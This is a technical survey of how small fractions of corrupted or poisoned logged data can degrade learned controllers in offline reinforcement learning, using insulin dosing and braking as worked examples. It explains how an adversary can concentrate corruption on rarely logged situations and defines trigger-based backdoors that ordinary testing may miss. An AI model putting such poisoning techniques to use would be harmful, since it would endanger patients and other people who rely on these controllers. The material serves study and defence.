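# How small fractions of corrupted training data affect safety-critical learned systems

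## Logged data, learned controllers and how corruption is counted

A controller is a device or program that measures the state of a system at intervals and selects the next action, such as how hard to brake, how far to open a valve, or how much insulin to give. Engineers traditionally write the rule for selecting actions themselves, but increasingly they fit it to logged data, which are records of the system's past states, the actions that people or machines took, and the outcomes. The fitted rule, which maps a state to an action, is called a policy, or learned controller.

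Learning from logged data is most useful where trial and error would hurt someone. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, note that earlier dosing algorithms, which learned by experimenting on simulated patients, needed between 1,530 and 7,000 simulated days to develop a policy. It would be unethical to let such an algorithm test doses on a real patient for years, but an algorithm can learn from a log of past doses without that risk.

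But logs contain errors. Sensors slip, staff enter a dose against the wrong hour, and someone with access to the database may change entries on purpose. To say how much a small share of wrong records can change what the controller does, we must first specify what counts as a record, how wrong a record may be, and whether the errors occur at random or someone chooses which records to corrupt.

### From a log to a policy

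Insulin dosing after heart surgery is one example. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used the hospital records of 5,228 patients to train GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends a dose for each hour of the first day in intensive care. The state consists of more than 70 features, including recent glucose readings, other drugs and whether the patient is on a ventilator. The action is the number of units of insulin given that hour, up to 10.

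The log also needs a reward, a number that scores each hour. Some authors use a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. GLUCOSE's reward is 0.2 while blood glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL. Below 140, it falls in a straight line to −1 at 70, the threshold for dangerously low glucose. Above 180, it falls to −1 at 220. It stays at −1 beyond either limit. The designers also subtract 0.001*a*² for a dose of *a* units, to discourage large corrections.

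A transition is one logged step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200, the nurse gives 4 units, and an hour later the reading is 165. If the later reading sets the score, the reward is 0.2 − 0.016 = 0.184, and the logged transition is (200, 4, 0.184, 165), with each state also including the patient's remaining features. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions from one run or episode. In this example it covers one patient's first day, or about 24 transitions. For a braking controller, it might cover one drive.

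Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from such a log. It trains a neural network to take each logged state and output an action close to the logged one, without using rewards or next states. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) notes that cloning mimics the behaviour in the dataset and does not try to optimise long-term reward. A cloned dosing policy will therefore copy the clinicians' bad habits as well as their good ones.

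Offline reinforcement learning aims higher. It looks for the policy with the greatest long-run reward, still using nothing but the log. In the common version that Emerson and colleagues describe, the algorithm learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of all the future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. It goes through the logged transitions again and again, and at each one makes the update

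*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ],

where *r* is the logged reward, *s*′ is the logged next state, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much the future counts: Desman and colleagues chose 0.67, so that a reward three hours away has about 30 per cent of its face value. If the best estimate at a glucose of 165 currently stands at 0.3, the transition above pulls the value of "4 units at 200" towards 0.184 + 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.385. In the simplest case the finished policy just takes the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

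That maximum also covers doses that no clinician in the log gave in that state, and the estimates for those doses are guesses. Because the policy picks the dose with the highest estimate, it tends to choose doses whose values are overestimated. The severity of this problem depends on coverage, which is how well the log includes the states and actions that the learned policy will visit. Desman and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log.

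Developers often test on logs as well. GLUCOSE scored an estimated 0.0 on held-out patients, against −1.29 for the clinicians who treated them, but GLUCOSE was not used to treat any of those patients. Its score comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses a log to estimate how a policy that did not produce it would perform. Testing only on logs is normal in medicine. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied on historical data alone, three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, and two used a simulator. A wrong record can therefore distort the training, the test, or both.

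### What can be wrong in a transition

A record is corrupt if it differs from what a clean log would hold, whatever the cause. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) considers errors in each of the four elements separately. In the insulin log, the state is corrupt if the chart shows a glucose of 260 when the patient's was 200. The action is corrupt if the chart shows 4 units when the pump delivered 1. The reward is corrupt if, for example, the scoring program applies the wrong threshold. A corrupt next state, for example a reading from another patient's blood sample, misrepresents what the insulin did. Only errors in state and action can affect a cloned policy, because cloning ignores the reward and next state.

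Treating the elements of a transition as separate is a little artificial. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* that in a log stored by trajectory, the next state of one transition is also the state of the following one, which leaves three independent elements. The overlap can be much greater. Emerson and colleagues define the state as nine glucose readings spaced half an hour apart, and refresh it every three minutes. One false sensor reading would then appear in nine states over four hours, and so in eighteen transitions, nine times as the state and nine times as the next state. A single false reading can thus make the count of faulty transitions more than ten times the count of faulty readings.

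Corrupted training data is a different problem from disturbed inputs after deployment. Pressure on the skin over a glucose sensor can produce a falsely low reading. If that happens while a well-trained controller is running, the controller may give the wrong dose until the pressure lifts. If the same false readings enter the training log, they can alter the learned dosing rule, which may then keep giving wrong doses to patients whose sensors work perfectly. Yang and colleagues make this distinction explicitly because most earlier work on robust offline learning assumed clean training data and disturbances at test time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction for deliberate attacks. According to an OECD summary, it lists poisoning (tampering with training data) separately from evasion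 (tampering with the inputs of a finished system).

### What "one per cent corrupted" leaves open

The corruption fraction, usually written ε, is the share of records that are corrupt. It needs a unit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count transitions: out of *N* in the log, up to ε*N* may be wrong. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use both transitions and trajectories, and tie the choice to when the error happens. (They also count additions and deletions, so a missing record is an error too.)

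Suppose a clerk mistypes a dose in a finished chart. The rest of the patient's day is unchanged, so it makes sense to count a single corrupted transition. Now suppose the glucose meter reads falsely high during the night, the nurse gives too much insulin in response, and the patient's glucose drops for hours. The later entries may be accurate, but they differ from what the log would have contained if the meter had worked. Liu and colleagues count such a case as one corrupted trajectory, however many of its steps changed.

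The same percentage of corruption means very different things depending on whether it is measured in trajectories or transitions. For example, a log of 2,000 trajectories with 1,000 transitions each contains two million transitions.

| Corruption | Wrong transitions | Trajectories touched |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of trajectories, every step wrong | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1% of trajectories, one wrong step in each | 20 | 20 |
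| 1% of transitions, packed into whole runs | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1% of transitions, spread evenly | 20,000 | 2,000 (ten steps in each) |
| 0.1% of transitions, one in each run | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In a log of 2,000 runs of at most 1,000 steps each, corrupting 1 per cent of trajectories affects 20 runs and leaves 1,980 clean. Corrupting 1 per cent of transitions also affects at most 20,000 records, but they can be spread across all 2,000 runs, ten to a run. In general, when runs have *H* steps, corrupting a fraction ε of the transitions can affect a fraction *H*ε of the trajectories, up to all of them. Random errors can also spread this widely. If each transition independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a run of 1,000 steps has no errors with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so most likely no run in the log is clean.

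A guarantee that a training method tolerates any 20 bad runs therefore does not cover 20,000 scattered bad transitions, or even 21 bad transitions in 21 different runs. However, a guarantee that it tolerates any 20,000 bad transitions also covers 20 bad runs of this length.

Real logs can be far smaller. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) uses a diabetes dataset with eight weeks of data per patient, treats each day as a trajectory, and has about 360 usable transitions per patient. A one per cent limit on corrupted transitions allows errors in three hourly records per patient. If corruption is counted by trajectory instead, the same limit allows no errors, because one per cent of at most 56 days is less than one day.

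Some papers count corruption in other units, and a stated percentage can understate how many transitions are corrupted. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), a record is a pair of trajectories with a label showing which one a judge preferred, so a single corrupted record can involve two entire runs. For its "mixed" corruption, *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) picks a given percentage of transitions at random four times, once for each element of a transition. If each draw picked 30 per cent and the draws were independent, about 76 per cent of the transitions would have at least one error.

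The percentage of corrupted data also doesn't specify how large each error may be. Zhang and colleagues allow arbitrary errors, so a corrupt transition may contain any state, action and reward. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows any reward and next state but assumes, for technical simplicity, that the state and action are correct. Most experiments instead limit the size of each error. Yang and colleagues altered 30 per cent of transitions with random noise on the scale of one standard deviation. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also corrupts 30 per cent of the data and limits the size of each error in standard deviations. Hourly insulin doses in the GLUCOSE training hospital averaged 2.2 units with a spread of 3.0. If that spread is a standard deviation, an error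 of at most one standard deviation could change a logged dose of 4 units to anything from 1 to 7, while an arbitrary error could change it to 0 or 10.

This is why 30 per cent in one paper may be milder than 1 per cent in another. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) combines the two quantities by multiplying the size of the dataset, the share corrupted and the scale of the error. For a simulated running robot with a log of a million transitions, 20 per cent at scale 2.0 comes to 400,000, and 30 per cent at scale 1.2 comes to only 360,000. The product is useful for bounded errors and breaks down for arbitrary ones, where the scale has no limit. (Readers who compare papers should also watch the notation: ε is the share of wrong records in Zhang and colleagues and the size of each error in Xu and colleagues.)

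Random corruption introduces errors without regard to their effect on training, while in chosen corruption, or poisoning, someone selects the errors for that effect. Zhang and colleagues assume the strongest version of poisoning, in which an adversary inspects the entire clean log before deciding which transitions to replace and with what. Random errors land mostly on ordinary hours, which the log records thousands of times, but an adversary can concentrate all the permitted corruption on a rare situation. The theoretical lower bounds on damage depend on the adversary being free to choose in this way.

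Many experiments labelled "adversarial" let the attacker choose how to change records but not which records to change. The 2024 study of mixed corruption selects transitions at random, then uses an attack algorithm to compute the most harmful change to each. Surviving such a test is evidence that a policy can tolerate harmful changes to randomly chosen records, but not that it would survive if an attacker also chose the records.

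### What counts as changed behaviour

The usual measure of damage is the expected return, the total reward that a policy collects on average over a run, with later rewards discounted. This measure is convenient, but it can hide differences in how dangerous policies are. For example, two GLUCOSE-style policies might give the same total dose each hour and keep a patient's glucose between 140 and 180 for 23 hours out of 24. In the remaining hour, one lets glucose rise to 230 and the other lets it fall to 50. Ignoring the discount, both earn the same return because the reward is −1 at either level, though a glucose of 50 is a much more urgent danger. Emerson and colleagues used a reward that punishes low glucose more severely than high, which would give the second policy a lower return.

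A safety case will therefore usually count constraint violations separately, such as hours with glucose below 70 mg/dL or braking distances over a limit. Frost and colleagues reported three outcomes for their simulated patients: return, the share of time in the target range, and the share of runs that ended early because glucose reached an extreme. The ranking of the training logs depended on the outcome. For the two reinforcement learning methods, the log with its original timing gave the highest returns, while a version resampled into finer steps tended to give the fewest early endings.

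Corruption can also change the action in one critical state while leaving averages almost unchanged. Only 7.6 per cent of the patients in the GLUCOSE development data had even one reading below 70, so a policy that chooses the wrong dose when glucose is just above 70 and falling might lose almost nothing in average return. Liu and colleagues therefore define two kinds of guarantee. The first is a lower bound on the expected return of any policy trained on a log with up to a given number of changes. The second guarantees that, in a particular state, the policy trained on the altered log takes the same action as the policy trained on the clean one. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which such a guarantee provably holds.

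A backdoor is the hardest effect to notice. It is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the controller's input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the policy may dose or brake exactly as a clean one would, with the same return and violation count, so a test that never includes the trigger will not detect the backdoor.

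## What theory says a corrupted fraction can do

Proofs about corrupted data establish either a lower bound, which is the damage that no training method can avoid in the worst case, or an upper bound, which is the damage that a particular method never exceeds if its assumptions hold. Most start from a model of contamination that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. In Huber's model, each record comes from the true source with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary other source with probability ε. Zhang and colleagues assume a harsher adversary, which picks its targets after seeing the clean log and so can also remove the good records that would have helped most.

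### One bad value in a list

The harm from a bad record depends on how the data are summarised. Suppose a patient has five glucose readings: 150, 160, 165, 170 and 180 mg/dL. The mean and the median are both 165. If a clerk types 1,800 in place of 180, the mean rises to 489 and the median stays at 165. If the clerk types 18,000, the mean is 3,729, and a larger error would raise it further. One wrong reading, however large the error, cannot move the median outside the range from 160 to 170. Two wrong readings cannot move it outside 150 to 180, but three can move it to any value.

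An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can move it without limit. For the mean of *n* values it is 1/*n*, which is practically zero in a large dataset, and for the median it is about one half. Smaller shares can still shift the median. If readings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, someone who replaces 1 per cent of them can shift the median by about 0.5 mg/dL. Collecting more data does not shrink that shift if 1 per cent of the readings are still corrupted.

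Limiting values to a plausible range also protects the mean. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, corrupting 1 per cent of the rewards moves their average by at most 0.01. The harm to a policy can be proportionally larger, because a policy depends on many separate averages, one for each kind of situation, and some of them rest on very few records.

### The malicious-noise limit

Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied the simplest learning task, in which a rule gives each case one of two labels, such as "brake" or "don't brake". In their model, an adversary controls each training record with probability ε and can rewrite both the situation and the label. They proved that no learning method can guarantee an error rate below *e* once ε reaches *e*/(1 + *e*). For an error target of 1 per cent, the limit on ε is 0.01/1.01, or just over 0.99 per cent.

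The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a log holds 10,000 moments of driving, a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb in 1 per cent of situations, and two candidate rules differ only in whether to brake in those situations. The adversary controls about 99 records, and about 99 of the 9,901 clean records show a pedestrian with the correct label, "brake". If the adversary turns all its records into pedestrians with the wrong label, the log supports both rules equally. The adversary could have produced the same log if the other rule were correct, so no method can do better than guess between them. A wrong guess means an error in every situation with a pedestrian.

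This adversary doesn't choose which records to corrupt, and doesn't need to, because it can turn any ordinary moment into a false record of a pedestrian. Random label errors are much less harmful. If every label flips with the same probability, below one half, the correct label keeps its majority among the pedestrian records, and a learner can overcome the noise with a large enough log.

When the target error rate is small, the limit on the fraction of corrupted data is almost equal to it. A developer who can accept one wrong decision in 10,000 must keep malicious corruption below one record in 10,000, unless some further assumption about the task or the errors helps. The limit applies only to single decisions in situations like those in the log, so it doesn't account for how a controller's mistakes can compound by leading it into new states.

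### Why the damage grows with dimension

Zhang and colleagues extend this kind of argument to offline reinforcement learning. They study linear decision processes, in which *d* numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair. The expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are both linear functions of these features. The simplest example is a table with *S* states and *A* actions, where each pair has its own feature, so *d* = *SA*. A run has *H* steps, and the expected reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the expected return is at most *H*. The performance gap is the difference in expected return between the best policy and the learned one.

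Their lower bound on the gap is a constant times *dH*ε. For every training method, there is some process on which the gap is at least this large with probability at least one quarter, even if the adversary changes only rewards. This holds however the designers spread their data collection over the states and actions.

Suppose a log holds a million transitions from a process with 100 glucose states and 10 doses, which makes 1,000 state-dose pairs. At least one pair must have 1,000 records or fewer. At ε = 0.05 per cent, the adversary can corrupt 500 records, all of them from that pair. Corrupting 0.05 per cent of the log can therefore corrupt at least *d* times ε, or 50 per cent, of that pair's records.

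Two processes could have produced the log. In Process 1, one well-known pair gives an average reward of 0.25 per step and every other pair gives 0. Process 2 is the same, except that the rarely logged pair gives an average of 0.5. Under Process 2, the rare pair's records contain about 500 rewards of 1, and the adversary sets them all to 0, so the log looks just like a clean one from Process 1. A policy that aims for the well-known pair then collects half the reward it could in Process 2, while a policy that aims for the rare pair collects nothing in Process 1.

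The horizon *H* comes in because the controller in this example can reach a state and stay there, repeating the same mistake at every remaining step. In the full proof, the unavoidable gap is (*H* − *k*)*d*ε/4, where *k* is the number of levels in a tree of states that the controller must descend. Since *k* is at most about half of *H*, the constant in front of *dH*ε is between roughly 1/8 and 1/4. With 24 hourly steps and *k* = 4, the gap is 20 × 0.5/4 = 2.5, in a process where the best return is about 10. (The proof takes for granted that the rarest pair is one where the controller can stay put. At least half of all pairs are of this kind, so restricting the argument to them costs at most another factor of two.)

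Once *d* reaches about 1/ε, or only about 100 features at 1 per cent corruption, the unavoidable gap is a fixed share of the total return. In ordinary robust statistics, by contrast, good estimators of a mean or a regression have errors that do not grow with dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner having to estimate *d* separate averages, which lets the adversary concentrate all its corruption on one of them.

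If the 500 errors fell at random, the rare pair's 1,000 records would contain half an error on average. But errors can also concentrate by accident. A glucose meter that misreads only at very low values puts all its errors into a situation the log rarely contains, and the same arithmetic applies as for deliberately concentrated errors.

The value *dH*ε describes the worst process in a large class, and few real processes give a reward for staying in one state, so it is not a forecast for any particular controller. The concentration argument applies more widely, and it is a reason to compare a corruption budget with the number of records for the rarest situation that matters rather than with the size of the log.

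### What coverage buys

Zhang and colleagues also give a training method with upper bounds. The method works backwards from the last step of a run. At each step, it uses outlier-resistant regression to fit a linear model to the logged reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

How well this works depends on coverage. The strongest assumption is uniform coverage, which requires the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix to be at least some number ξ. In a table, this means that every state-action pair makes up at least a share ξ of the log. When reward noise is small, the part of the gap due to corruption is at most about *H*³ε/ξ. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/*d*, this bound is at best *dH*³ε. That matches the lower bound in *d* and ε but is larger by a factor of *H*², which is 576 for 24 steps and leaves the two bounds far apart for someone who has to certify a controller.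 If we set the hidden constants and logarithms to one, the bound for a process with 100 features and 24 steps is smaller than the whole return only when ε is below 1/57,600, or about 0.0017 per cent.

Real logs rarely cover every state-action pair, so a weaker assumption is that the log covers one good policy. κ measures this coverage. In the tabular case, it is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. Under this assumption the method has to be pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of rarely logged actions. Its corruption term is about *H*²*d*√(κε). Because of the square root, reducing corruption a hundredfold, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, reduces this term only tenfold.

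It isn't clear whether the square root is necessary. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* removes it for general classes of value functions, which can include neural networks. (The class must contain the true value function and the result of a one-step update to any candidate.) The method gives less weight to a record the more unusual it is compared with the rest of the log. Unusual records have a lot of influence on the fit, so this limits what an adversary can gain by corrupting them.

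That paper measures corruption as a total, ζ, which sums how far the errors shift the expected reward plus next-state value at each logged step. For linear processes, the corruption term is *d*ζ/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs and the return is at most 1. The paper proves a lower bound of the same form, which applies even to methods that know ζ. The upper bound, however, requires both coverage of one good policy and a "well-explored" log, on which any two distinct candidate value functions give measurably different predictions. For linear processes, the paper derives the well-explored property from a condition on the smallest eigenvalue, which is again a uniform coverage requirement.

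The bound on damage still grows with √ε, where ε is the corrupted fraction, when logs have poor coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* obtains the same √ε rate for several agents learning from preferences. The known lower bounds are linear in ε and hold under uniform coverage, and the paper leaves open whether poorer coverage makes greater damage unavoidable. This question matters a good deal in practice because √ε is 100 times larger than ε when ε is 0.01 per cent.

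All these bounds assume more data than features. A hospital may have thousands of measurements on each of a few hundred patients, and the bounds then give no useful guarantee, even for a clean log. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) handle this case in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* by assuming that only *s* of the *d* features, not known in advance, affect rewards and next states. They count corruption in trajectories. If the log covers one good policy, their corruption term is about *H*³√(*s*κε), with no polynomial dependence on *d*. With 10 relevant features out of 5,000, replacing √*d* by √*s* makes the term about 22 times smaller.

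Tran and colleagues cannot use a separate penalty for each state and action, because a learner that doesn't know which features are relevant would have to base that penalty on its uncertainty about all of them, and the penalty would outweigh the estimates. They instead use an actor-critic method, in which one component evaluates the current policy and another improves it.

The regression step with the best guarantee has a squared error proportional to ε, but it must in general search through subsets of features, which is infeasible for large problems. The version that runs in reasonable time has a squared error proportional to √ε. At 1 per cent corruption, ignoring constants and after taking square roots, its error is about 0.32 instead of 0.1.

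Sparsity also doesn't help with situations that are rare in the log. If a good policy visits some state-action pair 1,000 times as often as that pair appears in the log, κ is at least 1,000, no matter how few features are relevant.

| Result | Coverage assumed | Corruption term, without constants | How corruption is counted | Largest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lower bound | any | *dH*ε | transitions | *H* |
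| Zhang and colleagues, upper bound | uniform | *H*³ε/ξ | transitions | *H* |
| Zhang and colleagues, upper bound | one good policy | *H*²*d*√(κε) | transitions | *H* |
| *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, linear case | one good policy and a well-explored log | *d*ζ/*n* | total size of errors | 1 |
| Tran and colleagues, upper bound | one good policy, few relevant features | *H*³√(*s*κε) | trajectories | *H* |

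### When nobody knows ε

The pessimistic penalty in Zhang and colleagues' method is proportional to √ε, so the user must specify ε, the fraction of the log that is corrupted. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can determine ε from the data when coverage is poor.

Their proof needs only a single decision between two actions. Suppose a log has 10,000 records of patients in the same state. In 100 of them the patient got dose A, and the reward was always 1. In the other 9,900 the patient got dose B, and the reward was 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The log could be clean, with dose A always earning 1, or an adversary could have corrupted 1 per cent of the log by rewriting all 100 records of dose A, which actually always earns 0.

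A method that finds the best dose from every sufficiently large clean log has to choose dose A here. If the log is corrupt, that choice earns 0.5 less reward than the best dose, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger log doesn't help, because a million records in the same proportions would have the same two explanations. Giving dose A to a few new patients would show which explanation is right, but a learner with only a log can't do that.

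When given 1 per cent as the possible value of ε, the method can ignore dose A, whose entire record might be false, and choose dose B. This is right if the log is corrupt, but if the log is clean the patient loses 0.5. The guarantee allows this loss because the log contains so few records of dose A (κ is 100, so κε is 1). Overestimating ε therefore makes the method reject good but rare actions, and underestimating it makes the method rely on false records about them.

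Uniform coverage removes this problem because every action makes up at least a share ξ of the log. Bounded corruption can therefore move an action's average by no more than about ε/ξ, and the method needs neither a penalty nor a value for ε.

If a log has gaps, ε has to be estimated some other way, such as by auditing the log against source documents. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* requires a known ζ in its theory but tunes the corresponding parameter in its experiments. Tuning requires a trustworthy way to score the resulting policies, which a corrupted log doesn't provide.

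### A bound for implicit Q-learning, in numbers

The bounds so far are for methods that theorists designed for the purpose. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for implicit Q-learning, an algorithm practitioners already use. The algorithm estimates values using only actions that appear in the log, then trains a policy to copy those actions, giving more weight to those that seem to have turned out better than usual.

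The theorem compares the policy that the algorithm would learn from the clean log with the one it learns from the corrupted log. The difference in expected return is at most the sum of two imitation errors, which normally shrink as the log grows, and a corruption term:

2*R*/(1 − γ)² × √(*M*ζ/*N*).

*R* is the largest possible size of a reward, γ is the discount factor and *N* is the number of transitions. *M* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, on either the clean or the corrupted side, between how often the policy the algorithm is meant to copy visits a pair and how often the log contains that pair. Its best possible value is 1.

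The formula squares 1 − γ because a different action can reduce future reward by up to about *R*/(1 − γ), and the policy can keep choosing differently for effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between two sets of action probabilities by the square root of an average logarithm of their ratio. The factor *M* comes from replacing an average over the states the policy visits with an average over the states in the log.

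With γ = 0.99, a common choice in simulated robotics, the largest possible return is *R*/(1 − γ), or 100*R*. If *M* = 1, the corruption term is 20,000*R* × √(ζ/*N*), which is smaller than the largest return only if ζ/*N* is below 0.0025 per cent. (If rewards can also be negative, the returns of two policies can differ by up to 200*R*, and the threshold is 0.01 per cent.) With *M* = 10, the threshold is ten times lower. The threshold is much higher for shorter horizons. At the discount factor of 0.67 that Desman and colleagues chose for insulin dosing, the same calculation with *M* = 1 gives about 2.7 per cent.

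ζ adds up the sizes of errors, so these percentages are not shares of corrupted records. One part of ζ, counted twice, is how far the corruption shifts the expected reward plus next-state value at each logged state. The other part is the logarithm of the factor by which corruption changes how often each action appears in that state. If the corrupted log contains an action that the clean source would never produce in that state, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

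For a log of a million transitions with *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is ζ = 25. Twelve rewards that are each wrong by 1 would stay within it, as would about 1,200 rewards that are each wrong by 0.01. But a wrong next state can shift the estimated future value by up to 100, which adds 200 to ζ, so one corrupted next state in a million transitions can push ζ to eight times the threshold. Yang and colleagues note that corrupted next states can make the bound very loose.

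They also observe that if ζ is at most ε*N*, their corruption term has the same √ε form as Zhang and colleagues' term. That condition holds if no corrupt record adds more than 1 to ζ, which is reasonable for small errors in rewards but not for wrong next states. But their theorem covers a log in which every record is slightly wrong, which a bound on the number of corrupt records cannot do. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm has found the optimal value function, an assumption they justify separately for unlimited data. In practice, corruption can damage that step too.

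A bound that exceeds the largest possible loss is called vacuous. It is true but rules nothing out, and it is not evidence that the loss will occur. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, implicit Q-learning lost about 31 per cent of its average score when random noise altered 30 per cent of transitions, a corruption rate far beyond the range where the theorem gives a useful limit. This result doesn't mean that the theorem is needlessly cautious, because the theorem also has to cover errors chosen to do the most harm. A developer who wanted to cite it in a safety case for a controller with γ = 0.99 would first have to show that the errors in each million transitions add up to less than 25, and knowing the error rate alone isn't enough to show that.

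## How feedback turns data errors into control errors

A controller's action helps determine the next state, so one wrong action can lead it into states that the training data hardly covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again. A classifier that mislabels one X-ray doesn't change which X-ray it receives next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this feedback breaks the usual assumption that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Kearns and Li's malicious-noise limit, which concerns single decisions, can therefore greatly understate the harm that corrupted records do to a controller.

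### How mistakes compound in behaviour cloning

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in a share *e* of the states the expert visits, and each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. Under Ross and Bagnell's bound, the policy's expected cost over *H* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *H*²*e*. The chance of a first mistake is at most *e* at each of the *H* steps. After that mistake, the policy may be in unfamiliar states and choose wrongly at every remaining step, of which there are at most *H*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, because on some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the run length.

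A lane-keeping controller that makes 1,000 decisions in a run, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, would average 0.1 mistakes per run if its mistakes had no effect on later states. Now suppose that the first mistake puts the car outside the lane and that every later step is also wrong, because the training log contains no examples of getting back. About 9.5 per cent of runs then go wrong, on average about halfway through, and the average across all runs is 48 wrong steps, compared with the bound of 100.

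Corrupted records can cause such mistakes. By the malicious-noise limit, an adversary who controls a share ε of the records can force an error rate of about ε. If those errors compound fully, the extra cost over a run of *H* steps can approach *H*²ε. For runs of 1,000 steps, this bound reaches the largest possible cost when ε is 0.1 per cent.

The growth is slower when mistakes are recoverable. Suppose that a single mistake adds at most *u* to the loss if an expert takes over right after it. If the policy errs at rate *e* on the states it visits, its extra loss over a run is at most *uHe*. With *u* = 5, the lane-keeping controller would lose at most 0.5 per run. Keeping the error rate low on the policy's own states is difficult. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learned policy, has an expert label each state it reaches with the right action, and adds the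 labeled states to the training data. A developer who has only a log can't get these labels and depends on the recoveries in the log. Those records may be few, so errors in them matter more than errors in records of ordinary driving.

### Small errors in continuous actions

Counting wrong actions works for a controller that chooses between "brake" and "don't brake". But a learned steering angle will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so the error rate *e* is 1 however close the angles are, and the bound *H*²*e* is useless.

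*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the errors instead, and finds that they can compound much faster than quadratically. It constructs a family of tasks on which a learner can closely match the expert in logged states, yet the error when the policy runs for *H* steps is at least a constant times 1.05^*H* times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^*H* is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

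These systems are stable whether or not the expert is in control, so the effect of any single disturbance dies away exponentially. Imitation can still fail because the learner doesn't know which of two candidate systems it is controlling, and the logs from each system and its expert are too similar to tell apart well enough. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a policy that closely imitates one expert may destabilise the real system. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would be poor imitation. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because the proof restricts the kind of policy a method may return but not how the method finds it.

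That result covers only smooth policies that depend only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It does not always hold for more elaborate policies. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary cloning suffered large compounding errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random noise, did better, and it improved further when it chose four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control, or random control, did worse at first but eventually beat every learned policy. If the system is unstable, the error of any method that only observes the expert grows exponentially in the worst case. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works, with limited compounding, when the expert's data spread widely enough over the states and the expert keeps the system stable.

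All of this concerns clean logs, where the initial error comes from having too few demonstrations. Corruption adds another initial error. More data may not reduce it, and feedback can amplify it in the same way.

### How a wrong value spreads backwards

While a policy runs, compounding carries a mistake forward from one state to the next. Offline reinforcement learning can also carry an error backward during training. The *Q* update adds γ times the highest estimated value in the next state, so it copies part of any error in that estimate into the earlier state. Further passes over the log copy the error to still earlier states.

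Suppose a wrong next state, such as a reading from another patient's sample, raises the estimated value of one dose by 1, and that dose now looks best. If the policy's best actions in the preceding states always lead to this one, the error is γ one step earlier, γ² two steps earlier, and so on, where γ is the discount factor. With the γ of 0.67 that Desman and colleagues chose, the error is 0.45 two steps (two hours) earlier and 0.02 ten steps earlier. With γ = 0.99, it is still 0.90 ten steps earlier and 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. If an earlier state leads to the faulty one only a tenth of the time, the error there is a tenth as large.

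Because the update takes a maximum over actions, it passes back more of an error that makes an action look too good than of one that makes it look too bad. Suppose two doses are truly worth 0.5 and 0.4. Lowering the better dose's value by 1 reduces the maximum only to 0.4, the value of the other dose, so an error of 0.1 passes back. Raising the worse dose's value by 1 lifts the maximum to 1.4, so an error of 0.9 passes back. Accurate records of the same dose in the same state dilute the error. With 50 of them, a wrong record that would shift the value by 1 on its own shifts it by only about 0.02. Conservative Q-learning gives limited protection against these errors, because the false record makes the action look like one that the log covers.

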